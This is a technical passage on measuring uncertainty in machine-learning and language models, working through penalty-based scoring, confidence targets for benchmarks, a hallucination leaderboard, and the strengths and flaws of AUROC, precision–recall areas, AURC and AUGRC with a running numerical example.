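That advice is useful for someone building a reward model, but the result behind it is weaker evidence about uncertainty than it seems, because the Skywork models also had higher accuracy. At α = 0.2, accuracy alone can raise the score a great deal. An always-certain model gains 0.38 when its accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. *RewardUQ* publishes the component rates and argues from them that the Skywork models also have a better balance of certain, correct predictions to certain mistakes. The score at α = 0 would have tested this more directly, because an always-certain model scores zero there whatever its accuracy.

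Larger models scored higher, with diminishing returns. As model size increased, the rate of certain and correct predictions rose faster than the rate of certain mistakes fell, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in the larger models. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the head ensemble's predicted ranges became sharply less reliable, and the ensemble's ranking score also got worse.

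### The width of the intervals

The values of β in the table above deserve more attention than they get. Dividing the overlap rule by the two uncertainties shows that a prediction is certain when

|r₁ − r₂| ÷ (u₁ + u₂) > β.

The ratio on the left is the confidence score, and β is the cut-off. In the example with rewards of 2.0 and 1.2, the ratio is 1.6, so the prediction counts as certain for any β below 1.6. β was 2 for the head ensemble and the dropout method, and 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head.

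Different values of β can be fair, because the spread of 20 small networks and the spread of a Bayesian layer's plausible weights are on different scales. Using the same β for both would be just as arbitrary. But *RewardUQ* does not explain its values, and its search over settings did not include β. Some of the differences between the four methods may come only from the cut-offs, like the gap between A and B. A fairer test would choose each method's β on validation data, as *UA-Net* does with its cut-off for images, or show how each method's score changes with β.

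Another weakness comes from giving each text its own interval. Reward models learn only from differences between rewards, so adding 3 to every reward doesn't change a model's preferences. Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble gives two texts rewards of 2.0 and 1.2, and the other gives them 5.0 and 4.2. Both rate the first text 0.8 higher. Yet the standard deviation for each text is about 2.1, so the intervals overlap at any β above 0.2 and the prediction counts as uncertain. To address this, *RewardUQ* adds a term to the ensembles' training that pulls all rewards towards zero. Measuring how much the members disagree about the difference between the two rewards would avoid the problem entirely.

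The researchers acknowledge that the trade-offs in their score may not match what users need, and that they did not test whether a higher-ranked method helps train a better language model. They also call for tests on more methods, datasets and model families, since all their models are derived from Qwen 3.

### Charging a stated price for mistakes

A more transparent score sets the penalty for a certain mistake directly. It gives one point for each certain and correct prediction, subtracts *c* points for each certain mistake, and gives nothing for an uncertain prediction. A scores 60 − 6*c* points and B scores 72 − 12*c*.

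| Penalty c | Break-even confidence | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 60 |
| 2 | 67% | 48 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | 42 | 36 |
| 9 | 90% | 6 | −36 |

The break-even confidence is the point at which answering becomes worthwhile. A prediction with probability p of being correct earns p points on average and loses c(1 − p), so the expected gain is positive only if

p > c ÷ (1 + c).

A and B tie at a penalty of 2 because 67% of the predictions about which only B is certain are correct, which is the break-even point. At a penalty of 9, B would score higher if it abstained on every prediction.

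The tie also matches the flip at α = 2/7, because that value corresponds to c = 2 for a model with 80% accuracy. On one set of predictions, choosing α is therefore equivalent to choosing c. The advantage of c is that it stays the same when accuracy changes, and that people can discuss whether a mistake in their hospital or call centre offsets 2 correct answers or 20.

The penalty score also works when a language model answers "I don't know", because it uses only the numbers of right and wrong answers the model gave. Unless α = 1, the ranking score doesn't work in this case. It depends on how many of the uncertain predictions are correct, and "I don't know" contains no prediction to check.

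### Telling the model the price

OpenAI's paper on hallucination proposes building such penalties into the tests that developers already use. Under ordinary grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing can raise the score but never lower it, so a model scores best by always answering, even when unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit for "I don't know", but it may still score that response below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

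Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers or have done so, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. The new part of the proposal is to state a *confidence target* t in the instructions for each question. Test-takers are told to answer only if they are more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the break-even formula solved for the penalty. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The paper pairs a target of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but by its own formula the penalty should be 3.) A target of 0 gives no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

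The argument for stating the target is that otherwise a test partly measures whether a model guesses the graders' intended penalty for mistakes, which determines whether caution or boldness scores better. A model that is told the target can be best at every penalty. For example, if A and B are the same language model under different instructions, it should answer as in B when told that the penalty is 1 point and as in A when told that it is 3. At 19 points it should decline every question, because even A would lose 54 points.

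OpenAI's paper calls this ability *behavioural calibration*. One can test for it by changing the target and comparing how often the model is right and wrong each time, without asking it for a probability. This makes the idea practical for long answers, which a model can phrase in countless ways. The paper leaves open whether existing models have the ability.

The proposal does not settle which targets to use. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but the paper calls this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. It instead accepts somewhat arbitrary or even random targets, as long as the instructions state them. It also notes that sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how bad each mistake is. For ranking methods, it makes sense to report results at several penalties, because a method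 that leads at all of them is a safe choice for almost anyone.

### A leaderboard with a penalty of one

AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Partly correct answers and refusals count as 0. A wrong answer loses one point and a correct answer gains one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. The instructions in the original version told models to answer only if confident and said that declining was better than being wrong, but they didn't give a confidence threshold.

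When the test appeared in November 2025, the best of 36 models scored 4.8, and only three scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Artificial Analysis acknowledged this weakness but considered it rare in practice, as even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones, and halved the total to 3,000. The score is now called the Net Score, but the scoring rule is the same. Most models score lower on the new version, though the leader now scores 54.

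The published results can also be used to rank the leading models at other penalties. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Carbon got 58% right, so it gave wrong answers to about 11% of the other 42%, or 5% of all questions. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 can be calculated from its accuracy and Net Score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard.

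| Model | Correct | Wrong | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

The published figures are rounded, so the scores at high penalties are approximate, but the order is clear. Fable leads when there is no penalty for mistakes, Carbon leads for penalties between roughly 0.6 and 4, and Argon leads above that. Fable and Argon have the same Net Score, although Fable gives about ten times as many wrong answers.

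The hallucination rate alone isn't enough to rank models, because a model can lower it by declining to answer. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis says its overall Intelligence Index combines the measures differently, with accuracy making up 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate making up 5%. By this formula, Carbon gets about 10.3 of the 15 possible points, Argon 9.6, Opus 9.0 and Fable 8.4. Argon therefore ranks above Opus, although Opus has the higher Net Score on the same answers.

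All these recalculations assume that the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty. A model told that each mistake loses 9 points might decline far more often. Fable attempted at least 90% of the questions, and its score under that rule would depend on whether it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The leaderboard can't show this because each model was tested under one fixed set of instructions, and so at only one level of caution.

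## AUROC: how often a correct prediction is held more confidently than a wrong one

When every prediction has an uncertainty score, one can test a method at all levels of caution on the same answers by moving the cut-off across the scale. The usual summary of such a test is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is a ranking measure, meaning it depends only on the order of the scores. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys 159 papers on uncertainty in language models. Of the 146 that test their methods against correctness, 81 report only ranking measures.

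### Drawing the curve

Each cut-off gives one point. Its horizontal position is the share of wrong predictions that are certain, and its vertical position is the share of correct predictions that are certain. If A and B come from one score with two cut-offs, the curve has these points:

| Cut-off | Wrong predictions that are certain | Correct predictions that are certain | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
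| Nothing is certain | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | (0, 0) |
| A | 6 of 20 | 60 of 80 | (0.30, 0.75) |
| B | 12 of 20 | 72 of 80 | (0.60, 0.90) |
| Everything is certain | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | (1, 1) |

Straight lines between the points complete the curve, and the area under it consists of three strips:

0.30 × (0 + 0.75)/2 + 0.30 × (0.75 + 0.90)/2 + 0.40 × (0.90 + 1)/2 = 0.74.

(A's PAvPU is also 0.74, but that is a coincidence.) If a score is unrelated to correctness, relaxing the cut-off makes correct and wrong predictions certain at the same rate, so the curve follows the diagonal and the area is 0.5. A perfect score has an area of 1, because all the correct predictions become certain before any wrong one does. A and B lie on the same curve, so they have the same AUROC, which doesn't rank one above the other.

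### Counting pairs

Comparing each correct prediction with each wrong one gives the same number. With 80 correct and 20 wrong predictions, there are 1,600 pairs. The 60 correct predictions in the most certain group each have higher confidence than the 14 wrong ones in the other two groups, which puts 840 pairs in the right order. The 12 correct predictions in the middle group add 96 more, for 936 in total. In 496 pairs both predictions are in the same group, and 168 pairs are in the wrong order. Counting each tie as half gives (936 + 248)/1,600, or 0.74.

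*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives the general formula. Applied to correctness, with C⁺ the confidence of a random correct prediction and C⁻ that of a random wrong one, it is

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻).

Ties affect the area considerably in this example. A finer score that also ordered the predictions within each group could make it as high as 0.90 or as low as 0.59. Methods that sample a language model's answer only a few times also produce ties, because agreement among five samples can take only a few values.

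### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order in which the scores rank the predictions, so it can compare methods whose scores are on different scales. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for this reason, since the confidence that a model writes next to its answer is often on the wrong scale and agreement between samples changes in coarse steps. The drawback is that a method gets a perfect AUROC even if its confidence is 0.99 for every correct answer and 0.98 for every wrong one.

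Pignet and colleagues proved that AUROC is highest exactly when a score ranks predictions by φ(x), the true chance that each is wrong, even though computing AUROC doesn't require knowing φ(x). In tests on artificial data, where φ(x) is known, AUROC had a correlation of 0.95 across many methods and settings with how well the scores matched the order of φ(x). On real data, with repeated human labels standing in for φ(x), the correlation was almost 1 for ImageNet photographs, 0.83 for a collection of texts and 0.65 for CIFAR-10.

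However, the highest possible AUROC may be below 1. If φ(x) is 0.07 for every case, no case is riskier than another, so even a perfect method would score about 0.5. A low AUROC can therefore mean that the uncertainty method is poor or that all the predictions are about equally risky.

The AUROC also does not depend on *accuracy*. If each wrong prediction in the running example appeared ten times, accuracy would fall from 80% to 29%, but both shares at every cut-off and the AUROC would stay the same.

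Finally, AUROC does not assess the cut-off that people will use. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026), on image segmentation, reports a case where this is useful. On some unfamiliar kinds of image, the model was uncertain about most pixels, including those it labelled correctly, so PAvPU was low. AUROC stayed above 0.7 on these images and averaged 0.81 over all the unfamiliar collections. The scores were therefore ordered well, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Anyone using that cut-off would still have received needless warnings about correct pixels.

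### When two curves cross

If one method's curve is above another's everywhere, that method is better at every cut-off. If the curves cross, the method with the larger area can still be worse for a given user.

A new score, C, gives 36 of the correct predictions in the same set of 100 high confidence and the other 64 predictions the same lower confidence. Its curve rises vertically to (0, 0.45) and then runs straight to (1, 1). The area under it is 0.725, slightly less than the original score's 0.74. The table shows how many points each score earns at its best cut-off when each certain mistake carries a penalty.

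| Penalty | Original score | Score C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 42 | 36 |
| 9 | 6 | 36 |

C is far better when mistakes do serious harm, because its curve is higher as long as fewer than about 23% of the mistakes count as certain. The original score is better over the rest of the range, which is most of the area.

One remedy is to measure only part of the curve. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), which tests whether disagreement between compressed copies of a small language model reveals its errors, reports a *partial AUROC*. It covers only the cut-offs that mark at most 20% of correct answers as uncertain, which are the ones that matter when withholding an answer does serious harm. Rescaled so that 0.5 is again chance and 1 is perfect, the partial AUROC is 0.64 for the original score and 0.55 for C. A hospital might prefer the opposite end of the curve, where at most 20% of wrong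 answers are marked certain. There, C gets 0.73 and the original score gets 0.58. A partial AUROC is therefore useful only if the region suits the application, and choosing the region requires knowing whether it is worse to withhold a correct answer or to trust a wrong one.

### Comparing different models

The problem is worse when the methods make different predictions. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, point out that each model makes its own mistakes, so separating right from wrong predictions is a different task for each. They conclude that AUROC should not be compared directly between models.

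AUROC can fall when a model improves. In the running example, suppose a new model corrects the eight errors in the most uncertain group and changes nothing else, not even its confidence. Accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, and the number of certain mistakes doesn't increase at any cut-off, but AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.55. It falls because the corrected errors were the easy ones to detect, and the model was fairly confident about the 12 that remain.

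Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, did the reverse with a real network. They started with an image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, then counted its 300 least confident correct predictions as wrong. The altered classifier is no better than the original at any cut-off. Its accuracy fell to 92.3%, but its AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. Ding and colleagues argue that AUROC is fair only for comparing methods that score the same predictions, and that using it more widely rewards making a model less accurate.

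### The case for AUROC: 523 image classifiers

In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 published ImageNet classifiers, mostly with the largest predicted probability as the confidence score. They argued for AUROC because the models differed widely in accuracy. If a measure includes accuracy, a researcher trying to improve uncertainty scores cannot tell whether an improvement comes from better scores or better predictions.

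AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. Among changes to training, *distillation*, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, helped most, often even when the imitated network had a poor AUROC. The ranking of models is now out of date, but the best results at the time came from a group of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The top model reached 0.885, ahead of a larger model (0.877) trained on four billion images with reliable uncertainty as a goal. Galil and colleagues could not explain why these transformers did so well, since others with similar designs did much worse.

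A more lasting result is that *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, usually improved AUROC. Engineers use it to correct confidence that is too high or too low overall, but with more than two labels it can also change how predictions rank by confidence, and so change AUROC. Suppose one prediction has a probability of 0.50 and a single rival label with 0.50, while another has 0.45 and ten rivals with 0.055 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares all the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The first prediction stays at 0.50, but the second rises to 0.87.

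The study's best evidence for AUROC is a comparison of two models. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than a small transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, but had the lowest AUROC of all 523 models. Its accuracy on the predictions counted as certain never exceeded 95%, whatever the cut-off. The transformer exceeded 95% at every cut-off that counted fewer than half of its predictions as certain. A user with strict requirements would therefore have chosen better between the two by comparing AUROC than by comparing overall accuracy.

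Galil and colleagues also reply to Ding and colleagues that it is unrealistic for a model to change its answer and keep exactly the same confidence. Across their models, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC was fourth in accuracy. This is good evidence that AUROC does not favour inaccurate models in general. But the correlation was 0.84 among 31 vision transformers and −0.70 among 15 EfficientNet-V2 models, so within some families the more accurate models tended to have lower AUROC.

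Galil and colleagues' other reply is less convincing. If one keeps changing correct low-confidence answers to wrong ones, AUROC eventually reaches 1, when every answer above some confidence cut-off is correct and every answer below it is wrong. They say the resulting model has improved because its users can now avoid every error. But the original model gives the same correct answers above that cut-off, so its users could have avoided every error too.

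### Methods that change the predictions

Many uncertainty methods change the predictions, so comparing them on only one model is not enough. Ensembles and MC dropout, for example, take their label from an average of several outputs and therefore make different mistakes from a single run of one network.

Galil and colleagues tested MC dropout with 30 runs on eleven networks. AUROC fell in every case, by between 0.007 and 0.023, and accuracy fell by at most 0.22 percentage points. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, an accuracy change of 0.2 points moved AUROC by only 0.005, even though they picked the images to have a large effect, so the changed predictions probably explain only part of the drop in AUROC. Also, the ordinary networks used the largest probability as their score, while the dropout versions used entropy, so some of the difference may come from the choice of score.

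Confidence scores can be compared fairly by having every method score the same set of predictions. However, this gives an ensemble no credit for the errors it would have corrected. Someone choosing a complete system also has to count those corrections, which requires a measure that includes accuracy.

### Scores below 0.5

*Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used fixed predictions in this way. A language model received a person's history and 20 items, such as books or news stories, and ranked the items. A ranking counted as wrong if the one item the person was known to have chosen was not in the top ten. Eight uncertainty methods then scored the same rankings for 4,000 cases and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Five of the eight appear here.

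| Uncertainty score | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the largest probability | 0.523 | 0.436 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.524 | 0.538 |
| Probability outside the top ten | 0.628 | 0.447 |
| Entropy, averaging five orders of the items | 0.546 | 0.559 |
| Disagreement among five sampled rankings | 0.533 | 0.381 |

On Qwen, six of the eight methods had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance. The average disagreement among sampled rankings was 0.18 when Qwen's ranking was wrong and 0.27 when it was correct, so the model was more consistent when it was wrong.

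The order of the items seems to be part of the cause. Several of the methods ask the model to name the best item by its letter, and Qwen's top choice was A in 82% of cases. This bias can make a model look certain for reasons unrelated to the person's taste. When Wu and colleagues averaged the probabilities over several orders of the items, the AUROC of the method based on the top ten rose by 0.19. The bias explains uninformative scores better than reversed ones, and the study does not fully explain why errors had *lower* uncertainty.

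Whether to read a high score as confidence or uncertainty has to be decided on separate data, like the choice of a cut-off, because one can only tell which reading is right after seeing which answers are wrong. Reading disagreement as confidence would raise its AUROC on Qwen from 0.381 to 0.619, better than any of the eight methods, but would lower it on Llama from 0.533 to 0.467.

The Qwen results also show that AUROC can be misleading when datasets are combined. After temperature scaling, it was 0.49 for news, 0.56 for books, 0.48 for films and 0.49 for businesses, but 0.54 for all four together. The combined figure includes pairs of predictions from different datasets, so an uncertainty score can improve it simply by being higher on the dataset with more errors, which doesn't help someone who works only with films.

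### The precision–recall curve

When errors are rare, a method can have a good AUROC and still raise many false alarms, so some researchers report the area under the *precision–recall curve* (AUPR or AUPRC). The curve plots uncertainty precision against *recall*, another name for uncertainty sensitivity.

| Predictions marked uncertain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (B) | 8/20 = 0.40 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
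| 34 (A) | 14/20 = 0.70 | 14/34 = 0.41 |
| All 100 | 20/20 = 1 | 20/100 = 0.20 |

A common way to compute the area is *average precision*, which multiplies each precision by the recall gained at that step:

0.40 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.41 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.38.

A random score would get an average precision of about 0.20, the error rate, rather than the 0.5 it would get for AUROC. If only 5% of the predictions were wrong, and the shares of correct and wrong predictions that are certain stayed the same at each cut-off, AUROC would still be 0.74 but average precision would drop to 0.12. At A's cut-off, 87% of the warnings would be false alarms, up from 59%. AUROC would not show this increase, which would matter to a doctor who has to check each warning.

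The same property makes the area a poor way to compare models. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that the area can rise because a model detects its errors better or because it makes more of them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, counting 20 more of the 10,000 predictions as wrong raised the area from 0.43 to 0.52, and counting 300 more raised it to 0.92.

*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain-tumour scans, reports average precision, AUROC and a measure called *lift*. Lift is above 1 if the uncertainty score tends to rank errors ahead of correct predictions, and its maximum is 1 divided by the error rate. Dividing average precision by the error rate gives a similar figure, which is 1.9 for the running example. It would be 2.5 with an error rate of 5%, so this correction does not remove the dependence on accuracy either.

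Methods that score the same predictions have the same error rate, so they can be compared fairly by the area under either the ROC curve or the precision–recall curve. If one method's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, so is its precision–recall curve. When the curves cross, the two areas may rank the methods differently. On Llama, Wu and colleagues' method of averaging over item orders had a slightly higher AUROC than one that measures how much the ranking changes when part of the input is missing (0.546 against 0.542), but a lower precision–recall area (0.427 against 0.435). Differences this small might be due to the particular sample of cases. If they were larger, it would be worth comparing the curves over the range of cut-offs that people will use.

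## Error rates when uncertain predictions are withheld

Researchers call withholding a model's uncertain predictions *selective prediction*, or *selective classification* when the model picks from a fixed set of labels. *Coverage* is the share of predictions kept, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. Unlike AUROC, selective risk depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the order of its confidence scores, so it is useful for comparing complete systems that make different predictions.

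### The risk-coverage curve

In the running example, the error rate rises as the cut-off lets in less confident predictions:

| Predictions kept | Coverage | Wrong among those kept | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain in A | 66% | 6 of 66 | 9.1% |
| Certain in B | 84% | 12 of 84 | 14.3% |
| All | 100% | 20 of 100 | 20% |

The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every cut-off. Its right-hand end shows the model's overall error rate. With a random score the curve is flat at that rate, and with a good score it drops steeply as coverage falls.

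Accuracy limits how far the curve can drop. If a model is right on a share p of all cases and keeps a share c of them, at most p/c of the kept predictions can be right. If 80 of 100 predictions are correct and 84 are kept, at least 4 of those kept must be wrong, so no uncertainty score could bring selective risk at 84% coverage below 4.8%. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to the diagnosis of rare diseases. Eight small language models named the right disease first for at most 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare conditions. Even if such a model answered only its most confident 10% of cases, at most 46% of those answers could be right, and only a more accurate model could raise that limit.

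The choice of uncertainty score can greatly affect how much withholding predictions lowers the error rate. Exomiser, a diagnostic tool that ranks genes, was right on 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases. It was right on 29.0% of the 10% of cases with the widest score gap between its first and second candidates. Its top score alone did not reliably identify the cases it was more likely to get right.

Anyone who knows what coverage they will use can compare methods at that coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports selective risk for image classification at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Developers of general-purpose methods don't know the coverage in advance, so they usually summarise the whole risk-coverage curve.

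### The area under the curve

The usual summary is *AURC*, the area under the risk-coverage curve. If Rₖ is the error rate among the k most confident of N predictions, then

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) ÷ N.

AURC is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. When predictions have equal scores, *ShiftGuard* averages over all their possible orders. By this rule, the running example has an AURC of 0.110. A random order would give 0.200, and a perfect order, with all 80 correct predictions first, would give 0.022.

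The *excess AURC*, or e-AURC, is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect order. Here it is 0.087. The e-AURC still depends on the model's accuracy, although the subtraction is meant to remove that effect and judge the score alone. In a test of 100 predictions, a random score has an e-AURC of 0.178 if the model is 80% accurate and 0.048 if it is 95% accurate, even though the score is equally uninformative in both cases.

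e-AURC can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose again that a new model corrects the eight errors in the most uncertain group and changes nothing else. AURC improves from 0.110 to 0.102, but e-AURC rises from 0.087 to 0.094 because a perfect order would now do better still. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, divides e-AURC by the value for a random order. A random score then gets 1 at any accuracy and a perfect one gets 0. The running example gets 0.49.

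AURC values from different papers are often not comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area by the width of the coverage range, which makes its values slightly larger than undivided areas. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a claim that one signal, based on how a language model's uncertainty changes during its reasoning, beat all the alternatives that take little compute. The original paper did not state the coverage range for its AURC, so the replication computed the area over the full range and again up to 73.7% coverage. The signal did not beat all of those alternatives over either range. AURC computed on a small test set is also a biased estimate of the value for all possible cases, though *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024)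 proves that the usual estimates converge on the true value as the test set grows.

Even a correctly computed area can lead a user to choose the wrong method. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that has a good area and does best at coverages of 50–70%, but does worse at 80%. Someone working at 80% coverage should choose another method.

### One measure for separate research fields

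Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argued for AURC as a common standard. Several research fields studied how to detect a classifier's failures, but they tested their methods in incompatible ways. Researchers studying misclassification measured how well a score separates right from wrong answers, usually on familiar kinds of image. Those studying *out-of-distribution detection* measured how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, which is a different task because a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Others measured calibration, or used scores such as the Brier score that combine calibration with how well predictions are ranked. So a method could lead in its own field without anyone comparing it with methods from the others.

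Jaeger and colleagues also argued that researchers must judge the classifier and its confidence score together, because anyone who adopts a method that alters the classifier also has to use the altered classifier. Unlike AUROC, AURC counts any errors that the alteration adds.

The benchmark covered six image datasets, including street numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue samples. It included ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and new classes. No method consistently beat the simplest baseline across these tests, which was to use the classifier's largest probability as its confidence score. Earlier papers had reported that many of these methods improved on that baseline, so the result suggests that much of the apparent progress came from narrow tests.

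*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to combine two of these fields. It gives each input two scores, one for likely errors and one for unfamiliarity, and uses the best pair of cut-offs at each level of coverage. Because it uses the best pair, adding a second score can never make the result worse. The area is a best case, since a user has to choose the cut-offs without knowing which predictions are wrong.

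### Why a few confident errors dominate AURC

Two years after recommending AURC, members of the same research group argued against it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, set out five requirements for a measure that covers all cut-offs:

- **Task alignment:** it depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the order of the confidence scores.
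- **Monotonicity:** it improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- **Interpretable ranking:** it rates an order by how many swaps separate it from the best order, as AUROC does.
- **Any confidence score:** it also works with scores that do not come from the classifier's own output.
- **Any kind of error:** it can use more than right and wrong, for example how well an outlined tumour overlaps the true one.

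By their assessment, AUROC fails on task alignment because it ignores accuracy. The Brier score fails on monotonicity because it also measures calibration, and it works only with probabilities. AURC fails on monotonicity and interpretable ranking.

The cause is the division by the number of predictions kept. An error in position r of the ranking counts towards the error rate at every coverage from r onwards, so it adds

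(1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/N) ÷ N

to AURC. The first terms of this sum are by far the largest. If the most confident prediction of all is wrong, selective risk starts at 100%, then falls to 50% if the next prediction is right, then to 33%. The table shows how much an error counts in a test of 10,000 predictions, relative to the average over all positions. Its last column is for AUGRC, the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose.

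| Position of the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 9,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Score C from the previous section shows how this breaks monotonicity. Its AUROC is slightly worse than the original score's on the same predictions, but its AURC is clearly better, at 0.086 compared with 0.110, because the 36% of predictions it ranks as most confident contain no errors. Traub and colleagues constructed a more extreme case with 20 predictions, in which the system with worse accuracy and AUROC had the better AURC.

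### AUGRC: counting accepted errors among all predictions

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with *generalized risk*, the share of all predictions that are both accepted and wrong. It equals coverage times selective risk, so in the running example it is 6% at A's cut-off, 12% at B's and 20% at full coverage. *AUGRC*, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, is its average over all levels of coverage:

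0.66 × (0 + 0.06)/2 + 0.18 × (0.06 + 0.12)/2 + 0.16 × (0.12 + 0.20)/2 = 0.0616.

In words, if one picked the coverage at random, 6.16% of all predictions would on average be errors that nobody caught. The same number follows from accuracy a and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

With a = 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.74, this is 0.26 × 0.16 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.0416 + 0.02, again 0.0616. The 0.02 would remain even if every correct prediction came before every wrong one, so only better accuracy can reduce it. The 0.0416 comes from errors that have higher confidence than correct predictions. AUGRC is also half the chance that, of two predictions drawn at random, both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher confidence. (Traub and colleagues leave out the "half".)

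When methods score the same predictions, accuracy is fixed and AUGRC is AUROC on another scale, so reporting both adds no independent evidence. AUGRC is more useful when accuracy differs. For example, correcting the eight most uncertain errors lowers AUROC even though fewer predictions are wrong, while AUGRC improves from 0.0616 to 0.0552.

The formula also sets how much accuracy counts relative to AUROC, and users might weigh the two differently. For a model with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.74, one more percentage point of accuracy improves AUGRC as much as raising AUROC by about 0.02. At 95% accuracy, the equivalent increase in AUROC is about 0.06. A small difference in accuracy between very accurate models can therefore outweigh a substantial difference in the quality of their uncertainty scores.

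AUGRC comparisons also need many labels. When two classifiers give the same answer for a case, that case's label can't affect which classifier is more accurate, but it can affect which has the better AUGRC if their confidence differs. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, ran 108 comparisons on nine datasets. Labels for the cases on which the classifiers disagreed were enough to decide every accuracy comparison but no AUGRC comparison. With ten sets of pretrained image classifiers, identifying the best confidence score with certainty took 68–91% of the 10,000 labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best AUGRC reduced this to 50–67%.

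### Six datasets and thirteen confidence scores

Traub and colleagues reused the 2022 benchmark to test whether the choice of measure matters in practice. They ranked 13 confidence scores by AURC and by AUGRC on ordinary test images from the six collections, averaging the ranks over 500 random resamples of each test set. The top three methods differed between the two measures on five of the six collections.

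Some methods ranked very differently under the two measures. On the original test set of BREEDS, a collection of everyday objects and animals, the entropy from MC dropout fell from fourth place by AURC to ninth by AUGRC. But second place had an AUGRC of 0.0063 and ninth place 0.0070, a difference of less than one uncaught error per 1,000 predictions. Traub and colleagues found most of the rankings statistically stable across the resamples, but with enough resamples of one test set, even a trivial difference becomes significant. The experiment does show that the choice of measure can change which method ranks first, though that method may be only slightly better than the others.

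The main finding of 2022 also held under AUGRC. No method beat the largest probability in every test, although MC dropout beat it in most.

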